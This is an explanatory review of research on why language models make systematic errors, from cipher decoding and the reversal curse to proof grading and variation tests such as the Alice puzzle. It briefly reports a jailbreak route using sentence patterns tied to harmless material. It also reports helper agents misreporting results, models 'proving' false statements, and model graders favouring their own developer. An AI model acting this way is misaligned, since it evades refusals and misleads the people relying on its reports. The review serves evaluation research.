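One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for all 25 possible shifts. But in C4, a large public collection of web text, three shifts are far more common than the rest: a shift of 1, the simplest example; a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used; and a shift of 13, which people use on message boards. GPT-4 decoded at least half the sentences correctly for each of these three shifts and under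 3% for every other shift. It scored 82% for a shift of 1, 76% for a shift of 3 and 2% for a shift of 2.

GPT-4 also decoded messages more accurately when the correct answer was likely text. With a shift of 13, it correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences, but only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words. Its wrong answers could be fluent, as when it turned a message saying that something had not been planned from the beginning into a sentence about being unprepared for the apocalypse.

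GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time but into reverse order only 32% of the time. Alphabetical order comes up in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. To check whether the rarer task was simply harder, McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort numbers, since ascending and descending order come up about equally often. It did about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so sorting backwards was not the problem in itself.

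The same held for arithmetic. GPT-4 got 33% right when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it got none right.

This evidence is behavioural, because McCoy and colleagues varied the questions but did not train models on more or less of a task. C4 is also only a stand-in for GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published. The fit isn't perfect. A shift of 13 is by far the most common cipher in C4, but GPT-4 decoded a different one best. High scores on common tasks could also come partly from test questions that leaked into the training text. Even so, the researchers derived their predictions from how the models learn, and all seven pairs of common and rare tasks came out as predicted.

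In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Rare tasks lowered its accuracy much less than they had lowered GPT-4's. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%.

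The researchers suspected that these tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made some harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also wrote much more reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right. The effect of how likely the answer was had not gone away. Accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

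OpenAI has replaced o1-preview several times since then. These results suggest looking for the effect in newer models with tasks hard enough to cause mistakes, because perfect scores on easy tasks cannot rule it out.

### Facts learned in one direction

Frequency also matters for single facts, and so does the order in which a text states the parts of a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed the effect of order in *The Reversal Curse* by giving GPT-3 extra training on invented facts, so they knew exactly how the training text had presented each one. One fact was that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. The extra training included thirty such facts, each in thirty wordings, always with the description before the name.

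The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions such as who composed the piece. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. On a second set of facts, which put the name first in training, it was right 50% of the time when the questions followed the training order and 0% when they reversed it. For this second set, the researchers also found that the model, given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the list, so its wrong answers were not near misses.

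Using larger models, more wordings and examples of other facts in both orders did not help models recall a fact in reverse order. But models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so they can follow the logic but lack a way to retrieve the fact that way from memory.

One simple explanation is that models learn by predicting the next word. Training on "The composer of Abyssal Melodies is Uriah Hawthorne" makes the name more likely after the description, but it doesn't have to make the description more likely after the name.

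Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect using facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. This produced 1,573 pairs, but when asked for the parent's famous child, GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of them, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows which order GPT-4 had read the facts in, and the company may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. People, too, might find it easier to start from the famous name.

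Later researchers changed the training and largely removed the failure:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in a text. On one reversal task GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A new method of extra training then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used every training text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept whole. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models that had used the same amount of computing power.
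- *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports a controlled test of whether models fail because they don't understand that one relation is the inverse of another. They did understand it, and once training included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in each direction.

The cause of the reversal curse is therefore among the best established of any systematic error. Training on more ordinary text may not cure it, because most facts are obscure and may appear in only one order. It is harder to say how often current commercial models still fail this way, since a fact that a model can recall in both directions may have appeared in both orders in its training data.

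### Arithmetic from many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that the four models it examined had neither memorised the answers to arithmetic problems nor learned a procedure that works on any two numbers, as column subtraction does. Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token and so has to produce an answer such as 158 in a single step.

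The researchers first found the parts of the model that do arithmetic. While the model worked on "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's activity with its activity from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this moved the model towards the other problem's answer, the component mattered. A few components copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where the later layers worked out the answer. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

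Next they examined single neurons in those layers. About 200 in each layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right. Many responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range a more likely answer. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to rules like these.

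Several rules of this kind can together find an answer that no single rule could. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of rules of thumb a "bag of heuristics".

To test whether the model relies on these rules to get sums right, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on sums where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. The drop was only partial because other rules still supported the right answer. When the researchers instead chose a sum and switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to it, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

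There is less evidence about how the model gets sums wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations. Either too few rules apply to the sums that the model fails, or the rules apply but promote the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the sums it got wrong, which counts against the first explanation. Those neurons promoted the right answer slightly less in total, which fits the second. The researchers did not test whether promoting the right answer more strongly removed the errors, so weak promotion is a plausible cause that nobody has confirmed by intervention.

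They also followed another model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. It already relied mainly on the rules when it first could do arithmetic well, and the rules built up gradually from there. The model did not start with a general procedure and lose it later.

A collection of rules like this would explain why errors recur. The same sum always activates the same rules, and if together they favour a wrong number, the model will tend to give that number each time. The result may not hold for models that split numbers into single digits, which could learn something closer to column arithmetic. It also doesn't describe a reasoning model that writes out its working, or one that uses a calculator.

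### Why 9.11 can look bigger than 9.9

Looking inside a model can produce a persuasive explanation for a mistake like the one in Karpathy's example, where a model failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Transluce, a research organisation, investigated nearly the same mistake in 2024, when Llama 3.1 8B ranked 9.11 above 9.8. Its tool lists the neurons that are active while a model processes a question, with a short description of the text that usually activates each one. The tool connected some of these neurons with Bible verses and others with the attacks of 11 September. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 9/11 comes after 9/8 in the calendar. Switching off neurons of this kind made the right answer more likely.

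This suggests that the model was treating the decimals as verses or dates. Switching the neurons off changed the answer, so they helped produce it. But a neuron's description is a guess based on examples of text that activates it. A neuron labelled "Bible verses" might respond to any pair of numbers separated by a punctuation mark, including software versions, where 9.11 also follows 9.8.

The repair is ambiguous as well. Switching off the neurons might make the model read decimals correctly, or it might just make the model favour the number with fewer digits, which would fix this question and break others. A researcher could test this by asking about 9.81 and 9.8, where the longer number is larger, and by switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison. A successful test would explain the error in one model, but it wouldn't show that other models make the mistake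 for the same reason, or what in the training produced it.

### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

Models can also rely on grammatical cues. An MIT-led team found that models link sentence patterns to topics, as Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* for MIT News. If a model often sees questions about countries built like "Where is Paris located?", it may treat that pattern as a sign that the answer is a country. It might then answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning. This shortcut is similar to the word-overlap rule in BERT, or to using distance to decide whether to walk to a car wash.

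To test the link, the researchers built training data in which each topic had only one sentence pattern. Then they kept the pattern and replaced the words with synonyms, opposites or random words. The models often still gave the answer to the original question, even when the new question was nonsense. When the researchers kept the meaning but changed the pattern, the models often failed.

The second result is more telling, because a person who knows where Paris is would not forget it when someone rearranged the sentence. In the first result, the nonsense question still contains "Paris", so a person who had to answer it might well guess "France" too.

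The researchers controlled the training data, so these experiments show that training can create the link. They also found the same behaviour in GPT-4 and Llama, but could only observe it there because they did not control the training. The link can also be dangerous. The researchers could get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse by putting the request into a sentence pattern that the model associated with harmless material. They have not yet tested reasoning models or looked for a remedy.

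### Invented details in a problem

Reasoning models can go wrong before they start to reason, by misreading the problem. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, found this with graph colouring. The task is to colour the points of a graph, some of which are joined by lines called edges, so that no edge joins two points of the same colour, or to say that this is impossible. In another version, people at a party don't want to wear the same colour shirt as a friend.

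The researchers tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On graphs with eight points and four colours, the models' most common error by far was to answer "impossible" when a colouring existed. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning or a detailed explanation, they often found it relying on an edge that was not in the prompt. An extra edge adds a restriction, so it can make a possible colouring look impossible. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answered "impossible" 39 times in the version with numbered points, and 33 of those answers would have been right if the edges it had invented were real. For Grok 3 Mini at its low setting, this was true of only 17 out of 143, so most of its errors had some other cause.

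The models tended to invent the same edges. When the points were numbered from 0 to 7, they most often added an edge between 6 and 7. At the party, they most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, the last two names in alphabetical order.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg tested the explanation in another way. They made a set of graphs that could be coloured with four colours, but not if an edge were added between vertices 6 and 7. For comparison, they made graphs with the same number of edges but without this trap. For almost every model, errors rose on the comparison graphs and rose further on the trap graphs. The researchers had used a mistake they saw in the models' reasoning to predict which problems would cause errors.

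This is strong behavioural evidence that invented edges cause wrong answers, but it does not explain why the models invent them. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that a model may confuse the prompt with its own earlier reasoning, or may represent the later numbers in a way that makes them easy to mix up, though they tested neither idea.

They had good reason to be careful. In an earlier paper, they had blamed the errors on the difficulty of searching through possible colourings, because models did worse on graphs that needed more searching. But those graphs also tended to have more edges. When they compared graphs with the same number of edges, the models did *better* on the ones that should have needed more searching.

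The stronger settings of o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors on the numbered eight-point graphs. On graphs with twelve points and six colours, they made errors up to a few percent of the time, many of them because they invented edges. Developers have since replaced all six models.

### Rewards for answers that a computer can check

None of these causes explains why models do well on some kinds of task and badly on others. Karpathy has suggested that part of the reason is how developers now train models after next-word prediction. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A program can check a proof or a piece of code, but not whether advice is sensible. Karpathy argues that models therefore improve fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check.

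The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. It would predict the improvement from GPT-4 to o1-preview on ciphers and acronyms, because those tasks have checkable answers and OpenAI trained o1 with rewards for reasoning. But o1-preview also wrote out its working before it answered, which might explain the improvement on its own.

Some failures seem to count against the hypothesis. A computer can count the r's in "strawberry" or check a graph colouring in an instant, yet models have failed at both. The hypothesis could still hold if developers didn't reward these tasks, and few may have bothered to reward counting letters. But developers seldom publish a full list of the tasks they reward, so outsiders can't check. A fair test would be to reward several copies of one model for different sets of tasks and see whether each copy's strengths and weaknesses match the tasks it was rewarded for.

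## How can an answer be right in most of its parts and wrong as a whole?

One false step can invalidate a proof, and one wrong line can stop a program from working, so an answer to such a task can be almost entirely correct and still be useless. Both of the usual ways to score these answers can mislead. Final-answer scoring gives full marks to a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, and partial-credit scoring, which gives marks for each part, can give high marks to work that fails as a whole.

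### What 99% accuracy per step can hide

Suppose a model attempts tasks of 100 steps each and gets 99% of the steps right, so it makes an average of one error per task. If any error ruins a task, the number of tasks it completes depends on how the errors are spread across the tasks.

If the errors are independent, every step has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 100 are right is:

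0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If errors occur independently and average one per task, about 37% of tasks have none. But if all the errors fall in one fifth of the tasks, those tasks average five errors each and always fail, while the other 80% are free of errors.

| | Independent errors | All errors in one fifth of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Tasks without an error | about 37% | 80% |
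| Tasks with at least one clean attempt in five | about 90% | 80% |

If a task has 100 steps and one wrong step makes it fail, a model with 99% step accuracy could fail every task or only 1% of them. It fails them all if each task contains exactly one error, but only 1% if it gets every step wrong in those tasks and makes no errors in the rest. We can't work out how many tasks a model completes from its average step accuracy unless we also know how its errors are spread across tasks.

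Step accuracy is a poor measure of progress for the same reason. If the model with independent errors halves its error rate, it completes about 61% of tasks instead of 37%. If the other model makes half as many errors in the tasks it fails, it may still fail all of them. Its developers would do better to find out what those tasks have in common.

### Proofs

In early 2025, the best models did about as well as top students in mathematics contests graded only on the final number. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could also write proofs, using the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest. Eleven reasoning models tried each problem four times.

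Two experts marked every solution out of seven, using marking schemes the team had written. For example, Problem 1 asks for a proof that the digits of a certain number all exceed a chosen limit once the number is large enough. A solution earned one point for giving a formula for the digits, three for rewriting it in a more convenient form, two for showing that the digits had to be large, and one for working out how large the number had to be.

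The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%. DeepSeek-R1 earned nearly all of its points on two of the six problems, averaging 7.0 on Problem 1 and 5.3 on Problem 4. A model that earned two points on every problem would have had nearly the same total without completing a proof.

The graders also recorded the first error in each solution. Most of the models did the algebra and arithmetic well, and the most common errors were in the logic. Models checked a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, or called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. In one solution, Claude 3.7 showed that a property held for one coefficient and then assumed it held for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find, and it did so in all four of its attempts at Problem 6.

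Many of these faults were systematic, since a model often tried the same wrong strategy on all four attempts.

The reverse also happened on Problem 5, where the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number meets the condition but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer, which may have led the model to look for one number although the problem had infinitely many solutions.

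These scores are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a continuously updated set of mathematics tests called MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 olympiad and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. This is a very large improvement on 2025, though sources differ on the earlier best score. *Beyond Benchmarks* puts the best score by a model released before the 2025 contest at just under 5%, while Petrov and colleagues counted Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%, among the models available before the problems became public.

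However, a model that is good at proving true statements may still "prove" false ones. In another MathArena test, models are given results from recent research papers, altered to make them false, and told to prove them. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%. GPT-5.4, which wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, therefore claimed to have proved about 62% of the false statements. Any such proof must contain at least one error, even if the rest is sound.

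In this test, asking for a proof implies that the statement is true, which puts some pressure on the model to accept it. But a mathematician who is wrong about a conjecture would ask in the same way.

### Yes-or-no answers in logic

A yes-or-no answer is especially easy to get right for a bad reason. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) therefore required models to support each "yes" with an example. Their problems are lists of conditions such as "Anna attends the party or Ben doesn't (or both)". The model has to say whether all the conditions can hold at once and, if so, give a guest list that satisfies them. A program then checks the list against every condition.

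A model that always answers "yes" when asked whether a problem can be solved is right about every solvable problem, but answering "yes" doesn't help it produce a valid assignment (a list of who attends, or its equivalent). On one family of solvable problems with 50 conditions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered "yes" 100% of the time but gave a valid assignment in only 8.3% of its attempts. Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" 93.3% of the time and never gave a valid assignment.

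Llama called 88.3% of the unsolvable problems with 50 conditions solvable, which confirms that it was biased towards "yes". On an equal mix of these problems and the solvable ones above, it would be right about 52% of the time, little better than chance.

GPT-OSS-120B is a less clear case. It classified 26.4% of the unsolvable problems as solvable, so it did not answer "yes" to everything. On a different family of 50-condition problems, 98.3% of its assignments were valid, which suggests that a problem's structure matters more than its length. A solver can also establish that a solution exists without finding one, so an invalid assignment doesn't prove that the "yes" was a guess.

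Partial credit would hide the failure here. A condition of this kind is false only when both of its halves are false, so someone who decided the guest list by tossing a coin for each person would satisfy three quarters of the conditions on average, and a score of 75% would show no skill. All-or-nothing marking avoids this problem, but it doesn't distinguish an assignment that breaks one condition from one that breaks twenty.

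The study tested seven freely downloadable models, which were not the strongest available when it appeared in February 2026. But its method works for any model and requires few resources, because a computer can easily check an assignment.

### Software that passes its tests

Automated software tests check more than a single answer, but they cover only what their writers thought to check. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such tests with the judgement of maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project.

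METR took its patches (proposed changes to the code) from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people that the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, so even good patches often fail a review. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

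Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests into the project.

The maintainers could reject a patch mainly because it did not fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. Only the first two reasons mean that the patch was wrong as a whole, since untidy code can still work. The Decoder, a news site, stresses that many rejections were for functional faults, not style. The mix of reasons also varied between models. Claude Opus 4 improved on its predecessor mostly by producing patches with only quality problems where the earlier model's patches had failed the tests, while GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

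Minor flaws in the patches don't explain the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments. When METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

Tests can also be too strict, because developers may write them to check one particular change, as OpenAI notes. But METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

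METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have removed many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better. This comparison is stronger evidence of how much test results overstate usefulness than an earlier METR comparison, which covered only 18 tasks and one model and used METR's own staff as reviewers.

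### Research that reaches the wrong conclusion

Nobody can write a test in advance for every way a research project might go wrong, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had researchers grade papers produced by AI. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent, a model that can run programs and carry out a long series of actions. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The original researchers, who knew the questions best, then graded the agents' papers as if for the conference.

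The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faults in their computing environment and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature and wrote two complete papers. Their early ideas resembled the researchers' own. Yet the researchers gave one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

The lower-scoring paper was sound in its parts but unsound as a whole. The agent had to design a way to detect when the data in a table has changed too much for a model's predictions to remain reliable. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly based on tests with artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no such method could exist, although it had about 110 hours left to look for one. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the experiments showed that a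 few methods had failed in a few tests, which doesn't establish that every method must fail.

The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring faults:

- poor judgement about what counts as publishable research
- uncreative responses to problems with the design
- failure to abandon an approach that wasn't working
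- poor use of time and money, with more than half the budget for model use left over
- gradual neglect of instructions, such as the limit on length

The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own reviewer rejected every draft in fifteen rounds of revision. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they never started again.

The agents' main weakness was in choosing what to test and what to conclude from the results. Dishonesty does not seem to have been the problem, as the researchers found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their experiments in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the mistake each time, so the checks on individual results worked.

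When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same faults appeared, though that agent spent its money too quickly instead of leaving it unused. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly without human help. The team also required a paper from each agent, so an agent could not just report that it had no answer.

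### Why reviewers miss a single fault

Finding one fault in a long answer takes much more work than reading the answer. If exactly one of 100 steps is wrong and a reviewer checks ten at random, the chance of finding the error is 10%.

Expert reviewers check selectively. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't ask them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This shows that a single review is unreliable, but not that either committee missed an error, since they may have disagreed about a paper's importance.

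A reader who checks only part of a model's answer has to decide which part, and the answer may give few clues. Students who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know that they have failed. The models that Petrov and colleagues tested almost always claimed success, though o3 did not in two attempts. Good writing can also mislead the reader. In the experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 made answers to the difficult business problem more coherent but less often correct.

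Faults can also be hard to find in a badly written paper. Nguyen complained that in the agent's paper it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". The AI reviewers in the same study spotted many of the faults that the human experts considered fatal, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents treated them all as about equally serious, so a review could mention a fatal fault without anyone acting on it.

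It is plausible that fluency itself makes reviewers miss errors, but this is unproven because none of this evidence isolates the effect of fluency. A direct test would put one fault into each of many sound answers, write a fluent and a clumsy version of each, and count how many reviewers find the fault in each version.

### Grading each step

Step-level grading makes selective checking unnecessary. A grader divides an answer into steps and decides whether each one follows from those before it. The grades show where an answer first goes wrong, and whether a model's errors are scattered across tasks or concentrated in a few. Petrov and colleagues came close to this by marking the main stages of each proof and recording the first error.

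One weakness of adding up the marks is that it treats the steps as interchangeable. In the scheme for Problem 1, a solution that lost only the two points for showing that the digits had to be large would score 5 out of 7, or 71%, without proving the result. Graders can address this by reporting both the average and the share of answers with no faulty step.

Graders also have to decide how to mark the steps after the first error, since a later step may follow logically from a false one. If they mark such steps right, a worthless argument can earn a high score, but if they mark them wrong, one mistake counts many times.

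A missing step is also hard to grade, because there is nothing on the page to mark as wrong. The agents in the research study might have earned good marks for most of their experiments, even though their main fault was that they didn't run better ones. A marking scheme can list the steps an answer needs only if its author knows the possible routes to a solution. Petrov and colleagues had to let graders depart from their schemes when a proof took an unexpected route, and an open research question has no such scheme.

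Models have also been unreliable substitutes for expert graders. In 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave points for unjustified reasoning even though they had the marking scheme and a correct solution. Human graders gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 out of 42, but o3-mini itself gave them 19.5. Another model, o4-mini, gave scores closer to the human graders' but favoured answers from OpenAI's models.

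Model graders had improved a great deal by 2026. On that year's olympiad, GPT-5.4 and the human reviewers both gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 47.0%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 66.1%, so the choice of grader still mattered. The human reviewers also started from the automated grades, which may have brought their scores closer to the automated ones.

The most rigorous form of step-level grading is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This removes the need to trust a reviewer, although someone must still check that the formal statement means the same as the original. Formal proofs are also much harder for the model to write. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5, which scored almost perfectly on olympiad proofs in ordinary language, could write valid Lean proofs for only 17.1% of 41 recent research results.

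## How do evaluators expose brittleness by varying a question?

In variation tests, evaluators change details that should not affect a question's difficulty, such as names or numbers, and compare success rates. This can show whether a model would fail the same question with different details. Grading every step of an answer can only show where that answer goes wrong.

### How a variation test works

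The evaluator starts by writing a template, a question with blanks for some of its names or numbers. An example is "Ben has A apples and buys B more. How many does he have now?" Replacing A and B with 3 and 4, and then with 5 and 1, gives two versions that have different answers but are solved the same way, so a model that can solve one should be able to solve the other.

The evaluator then asks each version many times. Thirty attempts per version are enough to detect a large gap in success rates but not a small one. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two versions, its measured success rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more about 15% of the time, but almost never by 50.

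A gap between versions can still have a simple cause, such as trouble reading a particular number. Control questions help rule this out by keeping the same text and numbers but asking for something simpler. A model that answers them correctly has the basic skills that the original question requires. A statistical test then estimates how likely a gap that large would be if the versions were equally hard for the model.

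### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure with a puzzle they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. In their template, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1 for any N, because Alice is also her brother's sister. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

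The researchers made four versions of the question, using numbers no larger than 7. They gave each model each version at least 30 times with every type of prompt. One type asked for the answer in a set format, another also encouraged careful thinking, and a third allowed only a number as the answer.

GPT-4 solved one version almost every time and another almost never. Chance cannot explain this, because the researchers made 60 attempts at each version and the difference appeared with all three types of prompt. GPT-4's average success rate of 48% does not show how much its results varied between versions. GPT-4o (59%) and Claude 3 Opus (51%) also did very well on some versions and badly on others.

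Most of the other models scored below 40%, and many never gave a right answer. Varying the question reveals little about a model whose success rate is already near zero, because the rate can't drop much further.

To find out whether the models lacked some basic skill, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the sentence about Alice's family and changed the question in three ways:

| Control question | Answer | What success rules out |
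|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Trouble reading the text or following simple family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Trouble choosing and carrying out an addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Trouble recognising that Alice is a girl and counting her with her sisters |

On these questions the large swings mostly disappeared, and models that had scored near zero on the original puzzle did well. The researchers chose the numbers so that the right answers matched the original's. This counts against the idea that the models avoid certain numbers, as GPT-4 seemed to when it counted 29 letters as 30.

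The models could therefore do each part of the task separately. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognise the same problem when its numbers changed. That is plausible, but the controls are easier than the original, since none requires a model to consider the family from the brother's point of view. The controls also don't explain why one set of small numbers should be so much harder than another.

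A majority vote would not have removed the errors, because the models' most common answer was wrong on versions with low success rates. The models often gave confident, plausible explanations for their wrong answers.

### Do reasoning models pass the test?

Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on three less familiar versions of the puzzle, because the original had been public long enough to have entered the models' training data. One version replaced brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The other two were harder puzzles, about an extended family and about groups of colleagues.

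Reasoning models did much better on average than ordinary ones, but many still swung widely between versions of the puzzle about friends. They did so despite high scores on MATH-500, a benchmark of advanced high-school mathematics:

| Model | MATH-500 | Puzzle about friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

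OpenAI's o1-preview was steadier and more accurate. The evidence on o3-mini is less clear. The paper's introduction lists it among the models with strong fluctuations, but the description of the results reports only weak fluctuations and an average above 70%.

A separate study supports the more favourable description. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) report on OpenThoughts, a project to build public training data for reasoning models. They gave each model they tested six versions of the puzzle about friends, 100 times each. Their own model, OpenThinker-32B, solved two versions almost every time and another almost never, while o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less.

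OpenThinker-32B is a distilled model, meaning it learned from reasoning written by another model. Guha and colleagues found large swings in all the distilled models they tested. However, their study isn't fully independent, since the two papers used the same puzzles and Marianna Nezhurina and Jenia Jitsev worked on both.

Writing out reasoning does not guarantee robustness. In an earlier version of the research, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), o1-preview reliably solved all six versions of the puzzle about an extended family, but o1-mini, from the same company, scored close to zero. Their training data is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether o1-preview had a more general method or had seen similar puzzles.

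### When the test leaks into the training data

Test leakage occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. It can make a brittle model look robust.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the Alice puzzle had leaked into the training data of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public. The model solved all four versions almost every time and did equally well when the researchers replaced Alice with Bob. But its success rate fell sharply on a puzzle with both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not published before the model's release.

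To test whether leakage could produce this pattern, they gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on puzzles generated from the original template, mixed with ordinary instructions. Before this training, the model scored near zero. Afterwards it solved most versions of the original almost every time and did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did badly on the puzzle with both Alice and Bob.

The experiment shows that leakage can cause this combination of success and failure, but not that it did so in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month is a short time for a new puzzle to get into a model's training, although the model might have learned from older puzzles of the same kind. The puzzle with both siblings may also be slightly harder.

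Llama's success with Bob means that evaluators may not get around leakage by changing a name in a public question, because a model can learn the whole template. A safer test uses unpublished templates.

### GSM-Symbolic

The kiwi problem described earlier comes from a much larger variation test. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM-8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions, showing each model eight worked examples first. The models always chose the most probable next token, so they gave one answer per question.

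Mirzadeh and colleagues arranged the variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every original question. Scores varied between sets. Google's Gemma2-9B, for example, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. The researchers call such variation concerning because every set requires the same reasoning.

This spread is weaker evidence of brittleness than it looks, because occasional random slips would produce at least as much variation. If a model had a 79% chance of solving any question, roughly Gemma2-9B's average, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

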